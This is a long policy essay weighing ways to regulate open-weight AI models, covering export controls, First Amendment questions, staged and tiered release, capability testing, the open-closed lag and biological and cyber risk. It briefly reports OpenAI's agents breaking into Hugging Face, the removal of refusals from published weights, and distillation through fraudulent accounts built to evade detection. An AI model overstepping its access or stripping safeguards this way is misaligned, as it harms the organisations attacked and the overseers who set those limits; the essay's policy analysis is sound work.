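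The order's legal basis was doubtful, because export controls traditionally apply to things that leave the country, and these weights had not. Lawfare argued that month that it was far from clear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The order still worked at once, because Anthropic was still running the models. The same letter would have achieved almost nothing if sent to a company that had already published its weights.

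Lawfare reported in July that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights the day after the order and advertised that businesses in any country could run it. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. The timing may have been a coincidence, but the order had just given foreign customers a strong reason to use models that Washington cannot switch off.

Applying export controls to open models would mean checking the identity of everyone who downloads one. According to Just Security, this would defeat the purpose of openness and do little about misuse at home, and thieves and middlemen would get around it, as they have with chips. China controls its developers, so it could stop a Chinese release before publication, which no American export control can do. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke describes a surprise Chinese proposal for new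 export controls as a sign that Beijing wants it known that it can cut off its open models, but is not doing so yet.

### Copies, hosts and cloud providers

All of these rules work only if someone can stop copies from spreading. Khawam's condition that export controls need the right chokepoints also applies to the other two. A model has fewer chokepoints the further it spreads. Before publication, one company has the weights, and officials can contact that company. Most developers then publish through a large host such as Hugging Face. After that, the weights may be on foreign websites, rented servers and private computers.

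A host under American jurisdiction can remove a named model within minutes, but keeping it off is harder. The host can calculate a short code, called a hash, from each uploaded file and reject any file whose hash matches a banned one. Changing a single weight, though, produces a different hash and leaves the model working as before. People also compress and fine-tune models for ordinary reasons, which also changes the hash. By August 2025, according to Brooks, developers had shared over 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen.

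A host would have to run uploaded models and examine their behavior to catch disguised copies. Some researchers are developing watermarks and fingerprints that survive modification and identify the original model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists these among its options, but warns that such signals are harder to maintain once the weights are public.

Cloud providers are a better chokepoint for the largest models, since most people who want to run one have to rent the chips. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which calls for the government to abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims, argues that companies providing access to models are often the best placed to act. A provider knows its customers and can refuse to offer a dangerous model as a service, but it knows much less about what a customer installs on a rented machine. To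 find out, it would have to look through private files, and customers such as banks and hospitals would object.

These measures would therefore mainly stop people without much skill or hardware. That is somewhat useful because there are many such people, though some will still find a version that someone else has altered and shared.

Developers abroad can avoid American hosts. Alibaba, for example, runs its own hosting site, ModelScope. The US government could order internet providers to block such sites, but users can get around a block with a virtual private network, and anyone who downloads a model can then share copies inside the country.

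Other governments may not want to cooperate. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers ask what a ban on open models would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The National Law Review reports that after the June order, President Macron of France warned that an American ability to turn off AI "from one day to the next" would damage economies that build on it. A government worried about this has reason to keep open weights available, even if it is also concerned about misuse.

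### Whether weights are speech

An American ban on publishing weights would also be challenged in court. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means requiring the government's permission before someone speaks. If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them looks very much like prior restraint.

The free-speech argument goes back to encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required a licence and the State Department refused to grant one. He sued, and a federal appeals court ruled that his source code was protected speech because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to each other. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing. The withdrawn opinion has no legal force, but a second appeals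 court reached a similar conclusion about encryption code in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, thinks the free-speech argument fails for weights. A programmer can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but nobody can learn what a model does by reading billions of numbers without running it or analysing it by computer. The numbers therefore function as instructions to a machine. He adds that weights are not speech just because people can learn from studying them, since almost everything would then be speech. He borrows the example of a padlock from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who noted that the best way to learn how a padlock works is to examine it.

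Rozenshtein allows exceptions for a restriction on weights that stops people from using a model at all, which might violate their rights, and for someone who publishes weights as a protest against regulation. The first exception is narrow, because most people use models through a company's service and don't need the weights.

Another Lawfare essay takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that language models have a good claim to count as pure speech themselves because they are models of expressive activity. The government would then have to satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a rule no broader than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot's opinion about the best Beatle is not a message from one human to another, but it doesn't claim that weights have no First Amendment protection. *Constitutional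 Law and AI Governance* expects courts to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights.

Rozenshtein's reading seems the better one, but a legislature shouldn't rely on it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. The Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to meet a short deadline and bear the burden of proof, and a judge had to rule quickly. An agency could follow the same procedure for weights if its tests were fast enough.

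Even if courts treat weights as speech, the government could still win. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did. A limit on releasing models that tests show can help make a weapon has a similar justification.

Milder rules may also face legal challenges. *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), in the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called the June order a prior restraint, although Anthropic's weights were never going to be public. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that laws that only require companies to disclose information may also violate the First Amendment.

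### Waiting before publication

Under a fixed waiting period, once a closed model reaches a new capability, nobody may publish the weights of a comparable model for, say, a year. Brooks mentions researchers who want such an enforced gap and call it "precautionary friction". Some companies keep a gap voluntarily. OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before its stronger closed model, GPT-5.

The wait would give defenders time to use a new model before attackers can. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Mowshowitz argues that it is "the bad scenario" when good and bad actors have the same model, even if that's better than bad actors having a superior one. In July 2026 American officials were already allowing operators of critical infrastructure to use Mythos while the public could not.

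How much the rule delays a release depends on how far the open model already lags:

added delay = waiting period − lag (or zero, if the lag is longer)

If open models trail closed ones by four months, as Mozilla estimates, a three-month wait would delay nothing. A six-month wait would add two months, and a year's wait would add eight. The regulator would also have to decide which closed model is comparable. If the open model reached a capability first, there would be no closed model to count the wait from.

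A fixed wait also works much better against some dangers than others. Software companies need only months to fix many of the weaknesses that a new model finds. Amodei worries that in biology, a capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He gives Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines, as an example. A year's delay would do little to reduce that danger and would hold up many harmless models.

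### Releasing in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* proposes widening access to a model as evidence of its safety grows. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, the developer could let verified researchers download it, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank vet the people who use their records. Others could experiment in a sandbox, where they could use the model without receiving its weights. Government safety institutes would help set the thresholds and the tests.

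The report's best argument for common tiers is that companies are inconsistent without them. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anyone could download DeepSeek's updated R1 for free, though it scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July. R1 may still have been less dangerous, since general benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, but no common standard required anyone to test for it.

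The middle tier is the fragile one, because each verified researcher has a complete copy of the weights. Suppose 200 people have them and each has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking them, through carelessness or on purpose. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Meta offered the first Llama only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. Sandboxes avoid this problem, but they limit what researchers can do.

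*Beyond the Binary* also admits that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. For those models, tiered release becomes a ban above a capability level. For less dangerous models, tiered release offers an option between a ban and a free download.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, say in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that open models should trigger concern at a lower level of capability than closed ones. The framework deserves attention because Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, publishes open weights itself.

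The framework considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. A developer should judge a closed model as it will run, with its filters and monitoring, and an open model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from it.

A developer puts each model in one of three zones. In the green zone, it may publish the weights if the risk would be broadly acceptable even if someone removed the safeguards. In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it suspends the release. How much testing a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit, while one well behind needs only a simplified check.

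Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested the model first, then customers got access through the company's service, and the weights came last, after the safety evaluations. This gave the company chances to find problems while it could still stop the release. But it did not make releasing the weights any more reversible, and within weeks a start-up was selling a version without refusals.

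The framework is voluntary, so a developer under commercial pressure decides for itself which zone its model is in. The threshold also depends on a society's ability to cope, so the same model may be above it in one society and below it in another, yet published weights are available in both. A cautious developer would have to judge by the least prepared country, while a company competing for customers will be tempted to judge by its own.

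### Testing every capable model

Amodei's July proposal is milder in form than any of these. It would require all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and says whether openness adds risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

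The idea has supporters outside Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models the same month. Just Security recommends judging each model separately, under independent oversight, and restricting riskier models to vetted researchers. Unlike nationality rules, a common test catches a dangerous American model and clears a harmless Chinese one.

A testing requirement would be hard to apply to every model. Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, which means the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because an engineered pandemic would hurt China too. That hope is reasonable, but without such an agreement, an American law could impose a test only on models whose developers or distributors want to do business in the United States.

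A duty to test also prevents nothing unless somebody must act on a bad result. The law could set a limit that every model has to meet, but Mowshowitz objected in 2023 that a single standard for open and closed models would either be too loose for open models or ban them in practice.

### Whether a common standard bans open models

Suppose a regulator measures how often people without scientific training can complete a difficult step in making a pathogen. With existing tools, 10% succeed. The law allows a new model to raise that rate by at most 10 percentage points.

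Without safeguards, a new model raises the success rate by 25 points, to 35%. The developer first applies to offer it as a closed service with filters and monitoring. Testers try hard to get around these safeguards, but people who use the testers' methods succeed only 14% of the time. That is an increase of 4 points, so the service passes. The developer then asks to publish the weights. Someone will remove the refusals, and users will be able to run the model without the filters, so the regulator counts the full 25 points and the open version fails.

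added risk = risk the model adds without safeguards − reduction from safeguards that last

This is 25 − 21 = 4 points for the closed service and 25 − 0 = 25 for the download. The limit is the same for both, so a standard strict enough for open models does not have to stop closed ones. Mowshowitz was too pessimistic on this point.

If none of an open model's safeguards last, the limit becomes a cap on what the model can do. As models improve, more of them will exceed that cap, and it could eventually prevent any frontier model from being released openly. But a weaker model that adds 7 points could be released with no safeguards. A developer could also filter the training data or remove a virology module before release, and the model would pass if it then added only 8 points, even after testers had tried to retrain it.

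The result also depends on what counts as an existing tool. Suppose a foreign laboratory has already published a model with which 33% succeed. Compared with that model, the new one adds only 2 points, so it may be released. This makes sense for a single release, since blocking it would protect hardly anyone. But three successive releases could each add 8 points, raising the success rate from 10% to 34% without any of them breaking the rule. The regulator could keep the original 10% as its baseline, but would then block domestic models while equally dangerous foreign ones remained available.

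Some critics of Anthropic raise an objection similar to Mowshowitz's, but in defence of openness. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, Iaso (2026) responds to Amodei's proposals, which include testing, by writing that advocating what amounts to a ban is advocating a ban.

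Amodei can reply that a failed test applies only to the model tested. The rule doesn't forbid openness, and a developer that finds a lasting safeguard can publish. That reply is fair if the regulator is equally hard on closed models, whose filters also fail, as Anthropic learned in June. If testers had found a trick that raised the success rate on the closed service to 30%, that service should have failed too. Iaso would have a point if the regulator took a company's word for its filters, because that would favour closed developers.

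### Permitting release until someone shows harm

Brooks would put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. He thinks governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce in a less burdensome way. In his view, the evidence for catastrophic risk is too speculative to justify more than that, and society has other defences, such as synthetic DNA companies' ability to refuse dangerous orders. He fears that if the best models are available only behind paywalls, everyone else will depend on a few companies whose systems they cannot inspect or change. Farahany, a law professor, summarises a similar argument by a colleague named Ho, who would gather evidence first because premature restrictions could backfire.

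The American government once took roughly this position. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, studied widely available weights under President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Its July 2024 report found too little evidence either to justify restricting them at the time or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. Biden's order had also required developers of advanced models to report to the government, which was one of the main ways to collect that evidence. President Trump rescinded the order six months after the NTIA's report, ending the requirement.

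Waiting for evidence is reasonable if it can arrive in time. If only an actual attack counts, the evidence will arrive after the weights are public and too late to restrict that model. Testing a modified version of the model can provide evidence earlier, and Brooks accepts something close to this. If necessary, he would require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes and document a considered decision.

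Brooks and Amodei disagree less about testing than about what to do when the results are unclear. Brooks would let the developer publish. Under the law Amodei proposed in November, the authorities could block a release if tests showed an unacceptable risk, and much would depend on how sure they had to be. They could reverse a mistaken block after a few more months of testing, but they couldn't undo a mistaken release, so an unclear result is a better reason to keep testing than to publish.

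## How far open models trail closed ones, and why it matters to both approaches

Richard Ngo, who had warned people worried about AI against making enemies of the open-source community, wrote in a July 2024 Twitter thread that open models would ideally lag a year or two behind the best closed ones. That would give people time to evaluate the big risks and prepare before everybody had the model. He thought open models already lagged by about this much, so he expected most of what mattered to happen at the closed companies. His position is close to the commenter's in the 2023 exchange, but Ngo added that if open models seemed likely to catch up, he would require a "responsible disclosure" period before anyone published the weights.

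The term comes from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and publishes the details after a set time, commonly 90 days, so the maker can fix it first. In Ngo's version, defenders could use a new open model, perhaps through its developer's service, while the weights stayed private. He wanted a fixed period because he feared red tape and special interests would bog down an open-ended process.

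Ngo's description was about right when he wrote it. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did so in the same month as Ngo's thread. Open models followed the next advance sooner. OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 came four months later, although it did not fully catch up.

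### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually calculate the lag like this:

lag = open model's release date − date when a closed model first scored at least as high

yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applies this to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests. In June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60. A short lag can therefore go with a large difference in ability if the leader has just made a jump.

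The lag also grows between releases. An open model that is three months behind when it comes out will be five months behind two months later, unless a better open model has replaced it. The calculation understates the closed companies' lead because it starts from the closed model's release, and the developer may have been using the model internally for months by then.

Several groups now measure the lag. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index and averages the lag of the leading open models. It also builds a hacking index from about fifteen cybersecurity tests. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines public tests with private ones it wrote. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

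In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes two ways it tests AI models' hacking ability. It gives models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some manageable for a data analyst and others requiring deep expertise. It also has them attack simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

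| Measured by | Open models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models up to October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Leading models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
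| AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

All of these figures are above zero, but none is close to a year, so Ngo's description of the status quo is out of date. It is harder to tell whether the lag is still shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed since 2025, but *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reported a slightly larger lag than Epoch had found the previous October.

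A one-month difference in the lag between open and closed models on Epoch's index probably means little. Epoch's May table gives Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's open model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3. At the low end, K2.6 would be weaker than GPT-5, which was then over eight months old, and at the high end it would beat GPT-5.5, which came out three days after K2.6. The uncertainty about the lag is smaller than that range suggests, because some errors shift every model's score in the same direction, but it is still more than a month.

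The choice of tests matters even more. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Opus 4.8 on a public set of graduate-level science questions, with both scoring about 91%. But on an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. GLM-5.2 also scored well below Opus 4.6, which is older than both models in Z.ai's comparison. Developers can prepare a model for public tests, deliberately or not, so the shortest estimates of the lag are the most suspect.

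AISI's figures probably err in the opposite direction, slightly underestimating open models, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer of them. More importantly, AISI warns that its results can't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April 2026, those two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen. A lag of four to seven months would have put open equivalents between August and November.

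### What independent tests found about Kimi K3

In July 2026 many people concluded that the lag had almost disappeared. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the company later published the weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading American models, in a ranking of front-end coding. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

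Moonshot AI itself claimed less in *Kimi K3* (2026), which says the model trails Fable 5 and Sol overall but consistently beat the other models tested. The footnotes give some reasons for caution. For several coding tests, Moonshot ran K3 with its own software and took rivals' scores from leaderboards or announcements. In one test of long programming jobs, 35% of the tasks set off a fallback in Fable 5, and Moonshot acknowledges that this may have lowered Fable 5's score.

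The American and British governments then jointly tested K3's hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In one test, models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 didn't achieve the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models.

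This was a preliminary test with few benchmarks, and it didn't measure ordinary programming, where K3 may well be closer. K3 still trails in broader comparisons. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that K3 came tenth on an index of practical work that Anthropic's Opus 5 led. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind and guessed six. He thought the gap had shrunk in months, but that each month now contained more progress.

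The lag didn't start falling towards zero after K3 either. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, had extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that the lag would vanish on 3 December 2026. He didn't believe the projection, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed at just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka found K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

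The lag may be about to grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* predicts that Chinese models will fall up to nine months behind, as Washington stops Chinese companies from renting chips abroad and American companies get better at preventing distillation. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it lacks chips. On the latest Artificial Analysis index, K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, though a change in the index's method accounts for some of the gap.

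### How distillation shortens the lag

Distillation saves a follower much of the leader's research. The leading company had to discover by expensive trial and error how to make its model plan a long programming job or notice its own mistakes. The follower can buy access to that model and train its own on examples of this behavior. The examples are more useful if they include the model's reasoning, so American companies now obscure that reasoning.

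In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had distilled Claude. Truth on the Market reports that this involved more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, named Fable as the source for K3 and said Moonshot had used a platform designed to evade detection. Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware.

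Even if Kratsios is right, Fable can't explain most of K3's abilities. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, just over a month before K3 appeared, so Moonshot had probably finished most of the pretraining by then. Fable's answers could have improved the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to carry out tasks. This fits Mowshowitz's impression that K3 is "somewhat distilled" and closer to the frontier in its later training than in its pretraining.

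The Decoder thinks K3's weak hacking results also support the allegation. This is plausible, because a model can only learn from answers that the stronger model gives, and closed models refuse many requests for help with attacks. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind in general and only four months behind in hacking, the opposite of what we would expect if refusals were holding it back.

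The best open models seem to depend partly on frontier training elsewhere and partly on their own developers' research. Moonshot, for example, claims that K3's new design and training methods make it about two and a half times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor K2, and nobody can copy a model's internal design from its answers.

Closed companies can do something about the first part. Truth on the Market points out that whoever runs a service can see how people open accounts, how they pay and what patterns their requests follow, long before a regulator could. Amodei wants government help too, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* lists a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation" among the policies he prefers to a ban. A crackdown would lengthen the lag without restricting anyone's right to publish weights, so it should appeal to both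 sides of the dispute.

### What a pause would do to the lag

If closed companies stop training for a while, the effect on the lag depends on how much open developers rely on them. Suppose that without a pause, closed models would reach some dangerous capability on 1 January and open models would match them on 1 May. If the closed companies pause for three months beforehand, their models reach it on 1 April instead.

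new lag = old lag − length of the pause + delay the pause causes to open models

| Scenario | Closed models reach the capability | Open models reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 January | 1 May | 4 months |
| Three-month pause, open developers advance independently | 1 April | 1 May | 1 month |
| Three-month pause, open developers depend on the frontier's outputs | 1 April | 1 August | 4 months |

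If open developers advance independently, the pause gives the closed companies three more months for safety work, but the public gets the dangerous model no later than it would have without the pause. Closed developers then have the model to themselves for one month instead of four. With a five-month pause, the open model would arrive first. Under this assumption, restricting only the closed companies' training could make open release more dangerous, so the restriction would also have to cover open developers or come with a release rule. Neither is easy when the open developers are in China.

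If open developers depend entirely on the frontier, a pause at a few American companies would delay everyone. Chinese laboratories would slow down even if no law applied to them, and the 2023 commenter's advice to ignore openness and focus on who trains big models would work fairly well.

A pause in frontier training would probably delay open models too, but by less than the length of the pause. If a three-month pause delayed them by six weeks, the lag would fall to two and a half months. The AI Futures Project expects Chinese companies to depend on American technology enough that a pause would slow them, but the evidence for any particular number is poor. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short and too partial to show much. The events of late 2026 may be a better test, since a lag of nine months would suggest that Chinese developers had relied heavily on American technology. But chip restrictions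 and defences against distillation tightened at about the same time, so it would be hard to tell which had mattered.

Followers would also depend less on closed models during a long pause. After about four months, they would have caught up with the best closed models on sale and would have nothing better to copy. They could still advance, but only through their own research and presumably more slowly.

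A pause doesn't stop open models from matching what closed models can already do in either case, because the closed models are still on sale and anyone can keep collecting their answers. A training rule does almost nothing for someone worried about an open model with the abilities that closed models had in autumn 2026. That person needs a release rule or better defences.

### Whether four months is enough to prepare

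Scott Alexander thinks the lag makes open models much less threatening. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he puts it at about six months and expects it to stay there. If companies had learned to align their closed models but some open model was dangerous, he argues, the closed models would have six months to warn people, prepare for the danger and work out a strategy. He expects the defenders to keep the advantage afterwards. He admits that nobody knows how to align AI yet, so his argument is about what open models would add to the problem if the companies solved their part of it.

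The window helps only if the closed developer notices the dangerous ability and tells others about it. Defenders then need access to the model, and they have to finish their work before someone publishes comparable weights.

A delay helps most with hacking, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws before attackers get it. The limits on access to Mythos gave defenders such a head start. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after the model appeared, which suggests defenders were using that time.

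But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install a fix. If the software's maker takes the customary 90 days to fix it, a four-month window leaves about one month for everyone to install the update. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed an experiment with fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. In it, the open model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

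Some organisations are also much slower to adapt than others. Papadatos, a critic of open-sourcing dangerous capabilities, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang changes its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Four months is probably enough for a large software company with early access to the closed model to prepare, but it is not enough for a hospital with old equipment and a small computing staff. The open model will probably also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

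Defenders need access to closed frontier models as much as they need time. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT. It defended itself with an open GLM model instead. A closed model's lead is worth little to defenders who can't use it, so a warning window needs a way to vet defenders in advance. In June 2026, Tom Uren argued in Lawfare that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That was premature, given K3's results a month later, but he was right that the restriction could only buy time.

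The argument is much weaker for biological weapons. Ngo pointed out that human bodies are a roughly fixed and very vulnerable target. Amodei thinks the defences would take years, in which case even Ngo's year or two might not be enough. Stopping the open release is the most useful thing anyone could do within four months. Some authority must already have the power to do that when the warning comes, because laws are slow. New York's RAISE Act, which requires much less than this, takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it.

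Alexander doesn't think advocates need to push for such a power yet. He expects small attacks before large ones, since AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and he thinks a government would ban open weights as soon as a few people had died. He also raises the best objection to this, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI improves so fast that nobody may attempt an attack before AI makes large ones possible.

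Suppose, for illustration, that attempts happen independently, about once every two years, and the dangerous interval lasts a year. The chance of at least one attempt in that year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%, so there would probably be no warning. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent. At two a year, the chance rises to about 86%. He also expects hacking alone to alarm people enough. Even if it does, a government might well respond by improving computer security and leave biology alone.

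Ngo's disclosure period would add time without waiting for an attack. Unlike a waiting period counted from the comparable closed model, it would start when defenders could first use the open model itself, so its whole length would count:

time to prepare = lag + disclosure period

If open models trail closed ones by four months and a 90-day waiting period is added, defenders would have about seven months. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within 11 days of launch. RedMonk finds that the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has grown across the industry, but increasingly for commercial reasons. Developers may therefore shorten it again when it suits them.

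Ngo's condition has not strictly been met, because open models have not caught up with closed ones and may soon fall further behind. But he wanted the disclosure period to preserve time for preparation, and the four-month gap provides a third of the minimum he had in mind.

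## Which approach does more against each kind of harm

Delaying the public release of a model's weights by a few months helps a lot against some harms and hardly at all against others. Comparing training rules with release rules requires tracing how each harm would happen and which step each rule would remove. Removing a step does little good if an attacker can easily find another way.

### What one more release adds

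OpenAI tried to measure the marginal risk of gpt-oss with a worst-case test, and Wallace and colleagues judged that publishing the model would do limited new harm.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI compared its model with a changing baseline, under its own framework and without external oversight. Each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next developer, so the small increases that Bengio and colleagues warn about can add up. If each release let 10% more people carry out some attack than could before it, nearly twice as many people could carry it out after seven releases.

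people able to attack after n releases = people able to attack at the start × 1.10ⁿ

If each release adds a tenth, the number more than doubles after eight releases (1.10⁸ ≈ 2.14), although every developer can truthfully say it added only a tenth. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* asks developers to review periodically whether the accumulated trend calls for a stricter threshold. That is sensible, but no developer will want to be the one that has to stop.

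Frontier training also adds risk. A company that trains a more capable closed model adds the risk of misuse through its own service and some of the risk from open models that other companies later distil from it. A rule on training can therefore prevent part of the harm that people blame on openness if open developers depend heavily on frontier models, but otherwise only a rule on release can. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones, and the answer probably differs by type of harm.

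### Biological attack

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the think tank's research on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information from a model one small step in a long process. An attacker still has to obtain materials, make and test the biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. A release rule would deny the attacker expert help from a model on a private computer, where it wouldn't refuse requests and nobody would monitor its use. A training rule would remove that help only if it stopped everyone from training a sufficiently capable model.

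Open models do give this help more readily. Guerra's team found that several of them were close to frontier models in ability and that their safeguards were cheap to remove. Some attackers wouldn't need to remove them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared 52 models and found that the most cautious refused almost every dangerous biology question, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

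Measuring how much the help matters is harder. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of AI assistance in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

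Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. AI seemed to help with some of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, but the difference just missed statistical significance. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

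Because so few people finished, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. The researchers also provided the laboratory and supplies, which a real attacker would have to find. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate of what frontier models can do.

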